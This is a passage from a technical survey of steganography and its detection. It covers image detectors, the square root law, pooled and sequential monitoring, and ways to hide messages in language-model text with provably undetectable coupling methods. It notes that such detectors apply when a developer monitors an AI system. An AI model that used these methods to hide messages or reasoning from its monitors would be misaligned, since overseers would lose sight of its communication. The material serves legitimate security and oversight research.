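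In a first test, Abecidan and colleagues denoised the suspect images with a known grid and hid a message in every one. A detector trained on photographs that had not been denoised did 50 points worse than one trained on the right source. TADA recovered a similar smoothing grid and reduced the gap to two points.

They then tried TADA on images from three Flickr users whose editing steps they did not know. Detectors trained on each user's own images had error rates of about 1% to 3%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate was with other training sets.

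| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same JPEG rounding steps, no other processing | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Closest of the eight sources for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Closest of the eight sources for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

TADA's ranges cover suspect sets with only innocent images, only stego images, or half of each. TADA was the most consistent method, although choosing a source for each image worked perfectly on the Nikon pictures. Every method trained on 1,000 pairs of cover and stego images, so the mixture contained only 125 pairs from each source and might have done better with more. On the Canon images, even TADA had an error of about a quarter, which is far too high for a search in which messages are rare.

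The conditions were also favourable. All the suspect images in a set came from one camera and had the same JPEG rounding steps, and TADA assumes they went through the same processing. Its single grid of weights cannot imitate resizing or strongly nonlinear editing. The monitor also knew the hiding method and payload size, and TADA used this to avoid areas the hiding program would probably have changed. Without that precaution, it did not reliably find suitable processing when the suspect set contained stego images.

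### Unfamiliar hiding methods in Stego Battlefield

A monitor often doesn't know the hiding method. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors work when the hiding method, payload type or cover source is missing from their training data. They used 12 learned hiding methods, seven that hide a whole image inside another and five that hide text. Most are neural networks trained to conceal and recover payloads. The payloads were hateful memes and harmful instructions, instead of the random bits used in earlier benchmarks. The covers came from 7,200 ALASKA 2 images and from DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs.

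Sun and colleagues trained eight detectors and reported each one's F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of stego images the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5 on test sets with equal numbers of covers and stego images. A score near zero means the detector finds hardly any stego images.

When training and test conditions matched, the best detectors were nearly perfect. On ALASKA 2 covers, the networks StegNet and SiaStegNet averaged 0.996 and 0.997 against hidden images, and about 0.97 against hidden text. A rich model with an ensemble averaged 0.80 against images and 0.58 against text. However, even with matched training, SRNet scored only 0.447 against DeepMIH, the hiding method that altered the covers least. SRNet trained on about 5,000 covers for at most half an hour, whereas it normally trains for days.

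The high scores against hidden images are weak evidence about detecting subtle steganography, because these methods hide enormous payloads. Mallet (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, examined several popular methods that usually hide an image as large as the cover. Hiding mixes the two pictures in a way that standard signal-separation techniques can recognise, and a detector using just eight statistics reached up to 84.6% accuracy. A rich model with a support vector machine exceeded 99%, far more than the rich model achieved in *Stego Battlefield*, so accuracy seems to depend heavily on both the hiding methods and the training.

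Changing only the cover source could make these detectors fail. StegNet scored 0.99 against a method called DS when both training and test covers came from ALASKA 2, but 0.03 when the test covers came from DIV2K. When SiaStegNet was trained on DIV2K covers, its score against the text-hiding method CLPSTNet fell from 0.98 on DIV2K test covers to 0.03 on ALASKA 2 covers. Most of the networks remained nearly perfect in both directions against PRIS and CRoSS, two methods that alter their covers heavily. But DS also alters covers fairly heavily, so visible distortion does not guarantee that a detector will work on new images.

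Detectors did no better against hiding methods they had not trained on. StegNet, trained on StegFormer, scored 0.98 against that method but 0.06 against DeepMIH and 0.01 against DS and CRoSS. SiaStegNet, trained on the text-hiding method HiDDeN, scored 0.98 against that method, 0.03 against CLPSTNet and zero against the other three. But some methods leave similar traces. XuNet, an older network trained on CRoSS, scored between 0.74 and 0.88 against four other image-hiding methods.

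When the hidden content changed from images to text, or the reverse, average F1-scores were only 0.10 to 0.30. F1-scores depend on the detection threshold, so a monitor with labelled examples might recover some of this loss by choosing a new threshold, but a monitor facing an unknown hiding method has no such examples.

The hiding methods themselves handled new covers much better. With CLPSTNet, trained on ALASKA 2, the recipient still recovered 98% of messages from DIV2K images without error. The methods did worse on new kinds of text. With instructions from a different collection, no text-hiding method delivered more than 49% of messages intact. A sender can discover such failures before posting an image by running the recipient's program on it.

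## Payload spread over many messages: the square root law and pooled detection

All the detectors described so far test one image at a time. A monitor who has a thousand images from the same sender can also add up evidence that is too faint to justify an alarm on any single image. The sender can counter this by hiding less in each image, and the square root law describes how much less.

### Ten times the payload in a hundred times the cover

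Suppose a cover consists of a million independent pixels, and the lowest bit of each is 1 with probability 60%. The sender overwrites randomly chosen lowest bits with an encrypted payload, in which half the bits are 1. A clean cover has about 600,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 490. Each payload bit lowers the expected count by 0.1, so a payload of 10,000 bits lowers it by 1,000, or about two standard deviations. A monitor who counts the ones and sets the threshold halfway between the two expected counts will misjudge about 15% of clean covers and 15% of stego objects.

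In a cover of 100 million pixels, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, because random variation grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A payload of 100,000 bits therefore shifts the count by the same two standard deviations. With 100 times as much cover, the sender can hide only ten times as much at the same risk, using 0.1% of the pixels instead of 1%. If the sender still used 1%, the count would shift by 20 standard deviations, and the monitor would almost never be wrong.

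Cachin's divergence extends this result to every possible detector. Let P(x) be the probability that an untouched element of the cover has the value x, and Q(x) the probability for an element that carries payload. If a small share β of n independent elements carries payload, the divergence between covers and stego objects is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{n}{2}\,\beta^2 I,\qquad I=\sum_x\frac{\bigl(Q(x)-P(x)\bigr)^2}{P(x)}$$

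in units of natural logarithms. The quantity I is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly hiding affects the distribution of a single element. In the example above it is about 0.042. The formula has no term in β alone, because P and Q each add up to 1 and their differences cancel, so the first effect that remains is proportional to β². To keep D constant, the sender must reduce β in proportion to 1/√n. The payload, nβ, then grows in proportion to √n.

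*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states that if the payload grows faster than √n, some detector becomes arbitrarily close to perfect as the cover grows. If the payload grows more slowly, the divergence shrinks towards zero and every detector ends up doing little better than guessing. Ker conjectured the law in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006.

The law makes payloads in bits per pixel hard to compare between images of different sizes. Under the law, 0.4 bits per pixel in a BOSS image of 512 by 512 pixels is about as detectable as 0.06 bits per pixel in a 12-megapixel photograph. Someone who keeps sending hidden messages from the same account also has to send them more and more slowly to avoid detection.

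### Conditions and tests on real images

The law applies only to imperfect hiding. With perfectly secure hiding, the divergence is zero and the payload can grow in proportion to the cover. The first proofs also assumed that the elements of the cover are independent, which is not true of pixels. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the law to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009).

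Ker also found that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the payload. A key of k bits can select at most 2ᵏ sets of positions for the payload, and if the key is much shorter than the payload, a monitor with unlimited computing power could check them all.

Coding complicates this further, because the law limits the number of changes, and a good code stores more bits per change when changes are rare. An ideal code stores about 8 bits per change at a change rate of 1%, and about 11 at 0.1%. With 100 times as much cover, the payload can then grow about 14-fold instead of tenfold. In general it grows as √n·log n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that other models allow growth in proportion to n, and attributes the disagreement mainly to different ideas of what counts as realistic steganography.

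In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker and colleagues (2008) tested the law with three real hiding methods. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) repeated the JPEG experiments, using the adaptive program J-UNIWARD to hide payloads and a rich model of 22,510 features to detect them. The experiments used 9,539 photographs from a single Flickr user's camera, cropped to ten sizes, and 10,000 BOSS photographs, cropped to eight. They took ten months of computing time.

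Vlasov tested four rules for setting the payload according to image size. When the payload stayed the same, detection became less accurate as the images grew. When it was proportional to the number of pixels, detection became more accurate. Accuracy stayed roughly constant when the payload was proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. Under this rule, an image of 1056 by 792 pixels carried 36,223 bits, and one with nearly four times as many pixels carried 70,252 bits.

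The fourth rule, √n·log n, kept accuracy slightly more constant in both collections. The evidence for the logarithm is weak, however, because log n increases by only about a sixth over the range of sizes Vlasov compared.

Image content limits the law's practical use. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) considers the law unusable as it stands because the law does not account for texture. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* reports that Ker's extension of the law to adaptive hiding does not seem precise enough for images of realistic size.

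### One full image or a thousand nearly empty ones

The same reasoning applies to a payload spread over a collection of images. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) describes a suspect whose computer contains many pictures. If investigators test each picture separately, they will get many false alarms even if the suspect is innocent. Pooled detection combines the results into a single verdict on the collection.

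Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures and the suspect wants to use 1% of their total capacity. The suspect can fill ten pictures completely or use 1% of the capacity of every picture. The investigators have a detector that estimates the message length in each picture as a share of capacity. On pictures with no hidden message, its estimates scatter around zero, with a typical error of about 0.01.

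The simplest pooling rule counts the positive readings. An innocent collection gives about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. A little payload in every picture raises the count to about 790, if the errors follow the distribution Ker used in simulations. Ten full pictures raise it only to about 505, which is well within normal variation.

But a rule that counts only readings near 1 would expose the full pictures. In Ker's test images, a threshold that catches half of all full pictures flags only about two innocent ones in 10,000. That threshold would probably flag about five of the suspect's ten full pictures, while an innocent collection of 1,000 would rarely contain even one picture above it. The same rule doesn't work against a payload spread thinly over many pictures.

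The sender's best choice and the monitor's best rule thus depend on each other. Ker concluded in 2010 that this game has no "pure" solution, meaning neither side has a single strategy that remains best once the other side knows it. Only a few special cases had been solved by then.

Averaging the readings avoids part of the problem, because a payload of 1% of total capacity raises the average by 0.01 however the sender spreads it. But a few extreme readings from pictures without payload can dominate the average. A likelihood ratio test can instead estimate how many pictures carry payload and how much each one holds, then compare how well that estimate and the assumption of no payload explain the readings. Ker calculated that against this test, the sender should spread a very small payload over all the pictures but concentrate a larger one in as few as possible, and that nothing in between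 is ever the best strategy.

Ker tested these rules on 14,000 stock photographs with data hidden in their lowest bits, running the detector tens of millions of times. When the payload used 1% of total capacity, detection was poor with ten pictures but improved rapidly as the collection grew. At 0.1%, detection was still poor with 1,000 pictures but much more reliable with 4,000. Averaging generally worked best in the collections tested, although the likelihood ratio test seemed likely to overtake it in larger ones.

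Pooling also makes small systematic errors in the detector matter more, because adding images reduces random error but not bias. On the stock photographs, the detector's average reading without a message was 0.00018, which is close enough to zero. On some other kinds of images, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed, it was 0.005 or higher. A bias of 0.005 gives the same average reading as a payload of 0.5% in every picture, so a large collection with no hidden messages will appear to contain them. Training the detector on similar covers removes the problem, but a monitor may not have any.

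Later pooling rules give more weight to images expected to provide stronger evidence of a payload. In Cogranne, Sedighi and Fridrich (2017), *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, the monitor knows the sender's spreading strategy and counts images more heavily if a payload would cause a large change in the detector's output. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) is about how a monitor should deal with the spreading strategy.

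### Evidence that accumulates message by message

These tests fix the number of images in advance, but someone watching a network receives new messages continually. A sequential test updates the evidence after every message and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide. In the standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the monitor adds the logarithm of each message's likelihood ratio to a running total. The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper threshold and clears the sender if it falls to a lower one.

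Suppose the monitor accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a missed detection rate of 5%. Wald's approximate formulas then give an upper threshold of ln(0.95/0.001), or 6.9, and a lower one of ln(0.05/0.999), or −3.0. If hiding shifts the detector's reading by a fifth of a standard deviation, each message from a hiding sender adds an average of 0.02 to the total. The monitor reaches a verdict after an average of about 320 messages from a hiding sender, or about 150 from an innocent one. A test with a fixed number of messages would need about 560 for the same error rates.

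A sender who does not know when the monitor will stop has to be more cautious than the square root law suggests. Suppose the payload in the i-th message is proportional to 1/√i. The total payload then grows in proportion to √n, but each message contributes evidence in proportion to 1/i. The total evidence therefore grows without limit, although very slowly, nearly doubling between the hundredth message and the ten-thousandth. To keep it bounded, the sender must reduce the payload slightly faster than 1/√i.

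Pevný (2014) notes in *Universal Batch Steganalysis* that Ker and colleagues still listed "any detector for multiple objects, or based on sequential hypothesis tests" among the field's open problems in 2013. Researchers have since made considerable progress on detectors for multiple images, but the later experiments described below use sets of a fixed size, so they do not test how well sequential monitoring works.

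### Finding the guilty sender

On a network with many users, a monitor may want to find out who is hiding messages before looking for the images that contain them. Pevný and Ker developed a method that compares each user with the majority. It works without labelled training images or knowledge of the hiding program, because it assumes that most users are innocent and takes their behaviour as normal.

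Pevný and Ker collected more than four million public images from over 70,000 users of a social network who said they were members of Oxford University. For the main experiments, they selected 4,000 users with 200 images each. The collection included scans, mosaics and computer-generated pictures, and some users had several cameras. They assumed that none of these images already contained hidden messages.

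The method computes 274 statistics for every image and transforms them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then measures the distance between each pair of users by comparing the differences between images within each user's set with the differences between images from the two sets. In the simplest version, this amounts to comparing the two users' average statistics.

The last step is to compute a local outlier factor for each user, which compares the user's distances from the ten nearest other users with those users' distances from their own neighbours. A score near 1 is ordinary, while a score of 2 means the user is roughly twice as isolated as the neighbours. Ker and Pevný (2012) found in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* that this method was more accurate than the clustering method they had used a year earlier.

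In each trial, Pevný and Ker hid messages in the images of one "guilty" user, then ranked all the users by suspicion. They ran 500 trials for each setting, with groups of 100, 400 or 1,600 users and 100 images per user. When the payload in F5 images exceeded about 0.15 bits per nonzero coefficient, the method identified the guilty user.

Here too, detection depended on how the sender spread the payload. The simplest distance measure had most trouble with a sender who filled a few images, because the statistics responded less and less to each additional bit in the same image. A measure that emphasised large deviations worked better against this sender, while a different measure worked better against a payload spread over all the images. *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (Ker and Pevný, 2014) presents the full method and analyses the contest between sender and detector as a two-player game.

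Using more statistics made the ranking worse at first. With 7,850 features and no training on hidden messages, a guilty F5 user who filled a few images had an average rank of 40 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for guessing. Noise from thousands of uninformative features obscured the evidence. Pevný and Ker therefore looked for combinations of features that respond strongly to hiding but vary little between innocent images. Finding them requires examples from some hiding program, though not necessarily the one the suspect uses.

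With combinations learned from F5, the guilty F5 user's average rank improved to 1.6. With combinations learned from four other programs, the average ranged from 1.9 to 8.8. JPHide was harder to detect, with average ranks between 7.2 and 15.5 when the examples came from other programs. These results are encouraging compared with the near-zero scores of many *Stego Battlefield* networks on unfamiliar methods, but ranking is a different task. It only requires the guilty user to stand out from the others, and the monitor does not have to choose an alarm threshold.

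That is also the method's main danger, because someone always comes first in the ranking, even if nobody is hiding anything. An innocent user who has an unusual camera or edits images heavily may differ from the majority more than a guilty user does. Pevný identifies differences between cameras and users as the main cause of false accusations. Most of the experiments contained exactly one guilty user, and none tried to determine whether a group contained any. If many users hid messages in the same way, they might look normal. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) still regard false alarms as an obstacle to finding a hiding sender on a social network in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*.

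One partial remedy is to let a detector withhold a verdict when the evidence is unclear. In a test on images from nine photographers, an ordinary classifier flagged 16.5% of innocent images from photographers missing from its training data. A pair of detectors, one trained to recognise covers and the other stego images, reduced this to 4.1% by giving no verdict when both or neither accepted an image. This left about half of the images undecided, which matters less to a monitor who has many images from each user.

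Investigators can use a high rank to decide whom to examine, but proof requires recovering the message. Pevný and Ker also developed a way to recover messages when a user has hidden several with the same password and investigators know the program. Each candidate password implies a message length in each image. Investigators compare these lengths with a detector's estimates, and wrong passwords gradually become implausible. In an experiment with OutGuess, six images were enough on average to identify the password.

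### Senders who test their own images

A sender can also use a detector to decide where to hide a message. Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich study this strategy in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, using modern detectors, whose response to a payload varies greatly from image to image. The sender can therefore place most of the payload in images where it barely changes the detector's output.

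This can make the safe payload grow faster than the square root of the number of images. *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024) found growth of about n^0.85, where n is the number of images, over at least tens of thousands of images. At that rate, a sender with 100 times as many images can hide about 50 times as much, rather than the 10 times that square root growth would allow.

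The reason is that a larger collection contains more images in which hiding is almost free. Let s be the amount by which a full payload shifts the detector's output for an image. Suppose the share of images with s² below a small value x is proportional to xᵃ. If the sender fills the k least responsive images out of n, their values of s² reach up to about (k/n)^(1/a), so the total evidence is proportional to k(k/n)^(1/a). Keeping this constant gives

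$$k\propto n^{1/(1+a)}$$

If a is 1, the payload follows the square root law. For four detectors, *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) reports measured values of a between 0.33 and 0.47, which predict exponents between 0.68 and 0.75. When the sender and monitor used the same detector and the sender filled the least responsive images, the observed exponents were similar, between 0.72 and 0.76.

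The sender loses much of this advantage if the monitor uses a different detector, even one no better than the sender's, because an image that seems safe when tested with one may seem suspicious when tested with the other. The exponent fell furthest when the sender used a rich model to choose images and the monitor used a neural network. It was then between 0.13 and 0.40 for a sender who filled the least responsive images. At 0.13, a sender with 100 times as many images can hide less than twice the payload. A more cautious sender, who spread the payload to cause equal shifts in the detector's output, still achieved exponents between 0.50 and 0.66. A monitor can therefore benefit from keeping its choice of detector secret.

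Senders can also choose which images to send. *How to Form Bags in Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2024) modelled a sender whose message would fill 15 images completely. To keep the chance of detection below 1% when the monitor's false alarm rate was one in 10,000, the sender had to spread the message over 46 images. By favouring images in which messages are hard to detect, the sender needed only 34. In tests on ALASKA 2 images, this strategy reduced the number needed by 20% to 50%, depending on the payload and the acceptable risk. But too strong a preference made detection easier, because the monitor could notice that the sender was posting unusually many images that hide messages well.

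## Hidden messages in text, from synonym swaps to language models

Text has nothing like the noise that hides small changes in a photograph. Changing a letter usually produces a spelling mistake, and changing a word may alter the meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason text can hold less hidden data than images, sound or video.

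Synonym swaps can hide much less data than an image can. If one word in ten has a synonym that would fit equally well, a 300-word email offers 30 choices between two words, or 30 bits, which is less than four letters of plain text. An image in the BOSS contest carried about 3,500 times as much. Text does have one advantage for the sender, which is that social networks deliver it unchanged but often recompress photographs.

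### Spaces, synonyms and syntax

The simplest methods hide a message without changing the words. They add extra spaces, insert zero-width characters, or replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a program that lists the character codes finds these changes immediately. Simple counts also reveal odd spacing, punctuation or fonts. Copying the text into another program often erases the message.

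Synonym substitution has much the same weakness as least-significant-bit replacement. The sender and recipient agree that in each pair of synonyms, such as "big" and "large", one word stands for 0 and the other for 1. Writers usually prefer one of the two. If the more common word normally appears 80% of the time, an encrypted payload reduces its share to about 50%.

In a text with ten such words, the more common choice appears eight times on average without a message and five times with one. A monitor who flags every text where it appears six times or fewer will wrongly flag 12% of texts without messages and miss 17% of texts with them. With 40 such words and a threshold of 26, both error rates fall to about 2%, so messages are harder to detect in shorter texts.

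Some designers responded with codes that preserve how often each synonym occurs, much as OutGuess had preserved the histogram. But a word must also suit its neighbours. People write "strong tea", not "powerful tea", so a monitor can look for rare word combinations instead of counting single words. Later programs checked each swap against the frequencies of short word sequences. More recent ones use masked language models such as BERT, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides.

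These models also help the sender decide where to make changes. The program in *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) picks nouns, verbs and similar words, because articles and prepositions are easier to predict. Adaptive image methods likewise favor areas that are hard to predict, such as gravel and foliage.

Other methods rearrange whole sentences, for example by switching between "the committee approved the plan" and "the plan was approved by the committee". Yan and colleagues consider this the least noticeable way to edit a text, but it offers even fewer places to hide a bit than synonym swaps do. None of these editing methods comes with a proof of security.

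### Letting the message choose the words

A sender with a language model can generate new text instead of altering an existing one, using the payload to determine which of the model's likely next words to write. The recipient runs the same model on the same prompt, gets the same list of candidates, and recovers the payload from the sender's choices. Fang and colleagues built one of the first systems of this kind in 2017 with a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time.

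Early systems distorted the model's probabilities. Suppose after "the weather today is" the model gives "cold" a probability of 50%, "sunny" 30%, "lovely" 15% and "grim" 5%. If the program gives each word a two-bit code, a random-looking payload selects all four equally often. Huffman coding, which Yang and colleagues used in 2019, gives more likely words shorter codes. A word with a code of k bits then appears with probability 1/2ᵏ. This is closer to the model's probability, but it can only be a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

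| Choice of the next word | cold | sunny | lovely | grim | Payload in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 3.1 |
| Two-bit codes for all four words | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Huffman codes | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| One-bit codes for the top two words | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.6 |

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. If the model gave the t-th of T words the probability $p_t$, the perplexity is

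$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 3.1 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.1 equally likely words. Two-bit codes raise perplexity because "grim" appears five times as often as it should. Using only the top two words lowers perplexity because the text never contains the less likely words that ordinary sampling sometimes produces.

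A sender who makes the text more fluent can therefore make it easier to detect, a conflict Yang and colleagues described in 2021. Very smooth text may impress a person but be more predictable than normal writing, and a detector can measure that predictability. Some designers now try to match the perplexity of ordinary text instead of minimizing it.

Detection also depends on the length of the text. In the example, Huffman coding produces a divergence of about 0.05 bits per word. By Cachin's bound, a monitor who tolerates no false alarms must miss at least 70% of ten-word messages. For 100-word messages with the same divergence per word, that minimum falls to 3%.

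In this example, ordinary sampling has an entropy of 1.65 bits, the most a word can carry on average without distortion. The two-bit codes and the Huffman codes both exceed this limit. Arithmetic coding, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019, follows the model's probabilities much more closely. But even with excellent coding, the text can reveal that it hides a message. Yan and colleagues note that many programs stop writing as soon as they have hidden the last bit, so the text breaks off abruptly.

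### From recurrent networks to language models as detectors

Detectors of generated text developed along with the generators. From 2019, researchers trained recurrent networks to recognise unlikely sequences of words. Convolutional networks instead searched for unusual phrases a few words long. Graph networks treat words, sentences or posts as points and connect those related in grammar or meaning, which helps them find inconsistencies between distant parts of a text. Most recent detectors start from BERT, which contains a lot of information about normal language before researchers train it to find hidden messages.

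Only five of the 60 neural detectors that Yan and colleagues reviewed can use large language models. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024) describes a detector in which the language model either writes its verdict in words or passes its internal features to a simple classifier. According to the paper, older detectors do poorly against well-concealed generated text because they cannot extract useful features from it. Bai and colleagues used ChatGPT without training it further, giving it up to 32 labelled examples in a prompt and asking it to judge a new sentence.

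The model in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) also writes its answer, and was trained by adjusting a small set of added weights. The paper reports better results than all existing methods, and good performance even when the training and test texts came from different collections. The detector relied on how fluent and sensible a text was, and was most likely to miss short texts with low perplexity. A sender whose model writes well therefore removes much of the evidence this detector uses.

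The usual test makes such results difficult to interpret. Of the 60 detectors, 46 used Twitter posts, 43 used film reviews and 31 used news articles. The covers are sentences written by people, and a hiding program makes the stego texts by continuing the opening words of those sentences. A detector can do well by distinguishing human from machine writing, even if it finds no trace of a payload. A fairer comparison would also include ordinary text from the same model. Without it, a high score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform where all the text comes from a model, as it does when a developer monitors an AI system.

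Text detectors also suffer from a form of cover-source mismatch. A detector trained on film reviews may mistake the abbreviations in a Twitter post for signs of a hidden message, and one trained on text made with Huffman codes may miss messages hidden with a better coding method. Since 2022, several groups have built detectors to address this problem. Some adapt to unlabelled texts from the new source, as TADA does for images, while others learn from a few labelled examples.

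Text steganalysis has no common benchmark comparable to BOSS or ALASKA, so it is hard to establish how much accuracy detectors across the field lose on a new source or hiding method. Researchers choose different datasets, language models, payloads and scores. Yan and colleagues compiled the published methods but did not rerun them under the same conditions, and list a shared benchmark among the field's nine open challenges.

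Hiding methods have advanced faster than the detectors that researchers use to test them. Of the 95 papers on generated text in the survey, 36 appeared in 2025 or later, but the five detectors that designers test against most often all date from 2019 or 2020. Most newer hiding methods work with any large language model, whereas most detectors do not use one. A method that escapes these five detectors has passed a weak test, as HUGO did when its designers tested it against the detectors of 2010.

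Text has also received less attention in literature reviews. Kheddar, Hemis and colleagues (2023) compared their review, *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types*, with nine earlier ones and found that all nine covered only images.

### Covers one can sample and covers one can compute

In 2013 Ker and colleagues argued that perfectly secure hiding requires full knowledge of the cover distribution. Photographers don't have this knowledge. They can take another picture of the same street but cannot calculate how probable that exact picture was. With a language model, the probability of a whole text is routinely calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

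A sender can hide messages using only samples from the cover distribution, but the method is very inefficient. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that secure hiding is possible if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The longer journal version, published under the same title (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009), also proves the converse, that if secure hiding is possible, then one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples from the cover distribution.

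The proof gives the monitor every advantage except the key. The monitor knows the hiding program, the earlier messages and the distribution of innocent ones, and may even choose the payload. Hopper and colleagues measure success by the monitor's advantage, which in terms of the two error rates is

$$\left|(1-\beta)-\alpha\right|$$

or the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A monitor who guesses has an advantage of zero. An advantage of 0.001 corresponds to an average error of 49.95%. The proof shows that any monitor with a substantial advantage could also break the cryptographic function behind the hiding program, with about the same computing effort. A monitor with unlimited computing power could still succeed.

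The sender must be able to draw independent covers that fit everything sent so far. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their method and warn that the proofs hold only if the sampling is perfect. A person asked to write a thousand independent versions of the same letter would probably repeat favourite phrases, and a monitor could use that repetition to detect hidden messages.

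The sender also needs about 2ᵇ samples to hide a block of b bits, so ten bits require about 1,000 samples and 20 bits about a million. Hopper and colleagues proved that no method that hides its payload in blocks can do much better if it has to work for every kind of cover. A sender can reduce the number of samples by dividing a long payload into small blocks, but each block uses another stretch of cover.

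When the sender can compute the probabilities, most of this expense disappears and a stronger guarantee becomes possible. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, studied hiding with zero divergence. Encryption first turns the payload into a string x that is equally likely to be any string of its length. Hiding is then perfectly secure exactly when

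$$\sum_x \Pr(x)\,\Pr(\text{send } c \mid x)=P_C(c)$$

for every possible text c. Averaged over all encrypted payloads, each text must appear exactly as often as it would from an innocent sender. Mathematicians call a joint distribution of payloads and texts that satisfies this condition a coupling.

Many couplings satisfy the condition, and some carry more information than others. If X is the encrypted payload, S the text and H the entropy, then the information that the text reveals to the recipient is

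$$I(X;S)=H(X)+H(S)-H(X,S)$$

The encryption fixes the first term, and perfect security fixes the second by requiring the text to have the same distribution as innocent text. The sender can therefore maximise the payload only by minimising the joint entropy H(X,S). Computing the exact minimum is impractical for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of it without weakening security.

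No detector can do better than guessing against such a method, however much text or computing power it has, and the square root law does not apply. If the model's choices have an average entropy of two bits per token, a text of 500 tokens can carry up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method by hiding 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and of two other models, one that generates speech and one that generates images. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding errors, while for arithmetic coding and another earlier method it was many orders of magnitude larger. The recipient misread fewer than one bit in a million.

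The most efficient version took about ten times as long as running GPT-2 alone. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), by Ruiyi Yan and Yugo Murawaki, describes the 2022 method as too slow for practical use with a full vocabulary. Their method uses almost all the available entropy and needs much less computation. It is one of four methods in the survey that leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step.

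### What remains for the monitor

These proofs compare text from a hiding program with text from the same model. They don't cover how the parties obtained their key, what software they keep, or whether anyone would expect them to send such a text. They also assume a passive monitor. A monitor who changes even a few words may prevent the recipient from reading the hidden message.

The parties first need a secret key. Perfect security requires as many random key bits as payload bits. If they stretch a short key into a long one by computation, as most software does, the guarantee holds only against monitors with limited computing power. People also choose weak passwords, which a monitor who knows the program and model can try to guess, as Provos and Honeyman did with images.

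The parties must also agree on the prompt. If they always use the same one, their texts will keep covering the same subject. If they change it, they have to tell each other, and that message needs protection too. The software may also be evidence. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* warns that a monitor might find a steganography app on a user's phone.

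Relying on a shared model causes practical problems, because the recipient usually has to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that language models on company servers can return different probabilities for the same prompt. The same text can also split into tokens in more than one way. If the sender's program produces "any" followed by "one", the recipient's may read "anyone" as a single token and fall out of sync with the sender's. These failures do not reveal the message to the monitor, but they can force the sender to repeat it or use a more error-tolerant method.

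Repairs can reintroduce detectable traces. Some programs avoid ambiguous splits by removing tokens from the list of candidates, which changes the distribution. A monitor with the same model can then look for words that appear less often than they should. Of the six repairs in the survey's comparison, only SyncPool removes all errors from ambiguous splits and also preserves the distribution. But its payload falls to zero if the sender uses the model's whole vocabulary.

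Xiang and colleagues leave the text unchanged. They retrain a masked language model so that comparing its predictions with an ordinary text yields the payload. At each chosen position, the recipient reads a 0 if the actual word is the model's top prediction and a 1 if it isn't. There is no change in the text to detect, but the recipient needs the retrained model, whose weights depend on the payload. The sender has in effect moved the message from the text into the model, and a monitor may notice the unusual transfer of a large file.

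Faulty randomness can break a method's proven security even if the parties have a good key. According to a summary of *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, the simple form of range coding reuses random values from one step to the next, which leaves a statistical bias that a monitor could detect. Yan and Murawaki's method draws a new random value at each step to prevent this. Hopper and colleagues' proof similarly requires a counter that never returns to an earlier value.

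Computers also store probabilities with limited precision. Suppose a hiding program rounds probabilities to multiples of 1/65,536 and never selects words whose probability rounds to zero. If such words together have a probability of 0.1% at each step, an ordinary text of 5,000 tokens should contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites research on detecting this type of flaw, which is called "low-probability vanishing" in the title of the cited work. Testing for the missing words requires a lot of text and the model's exact probabilities.

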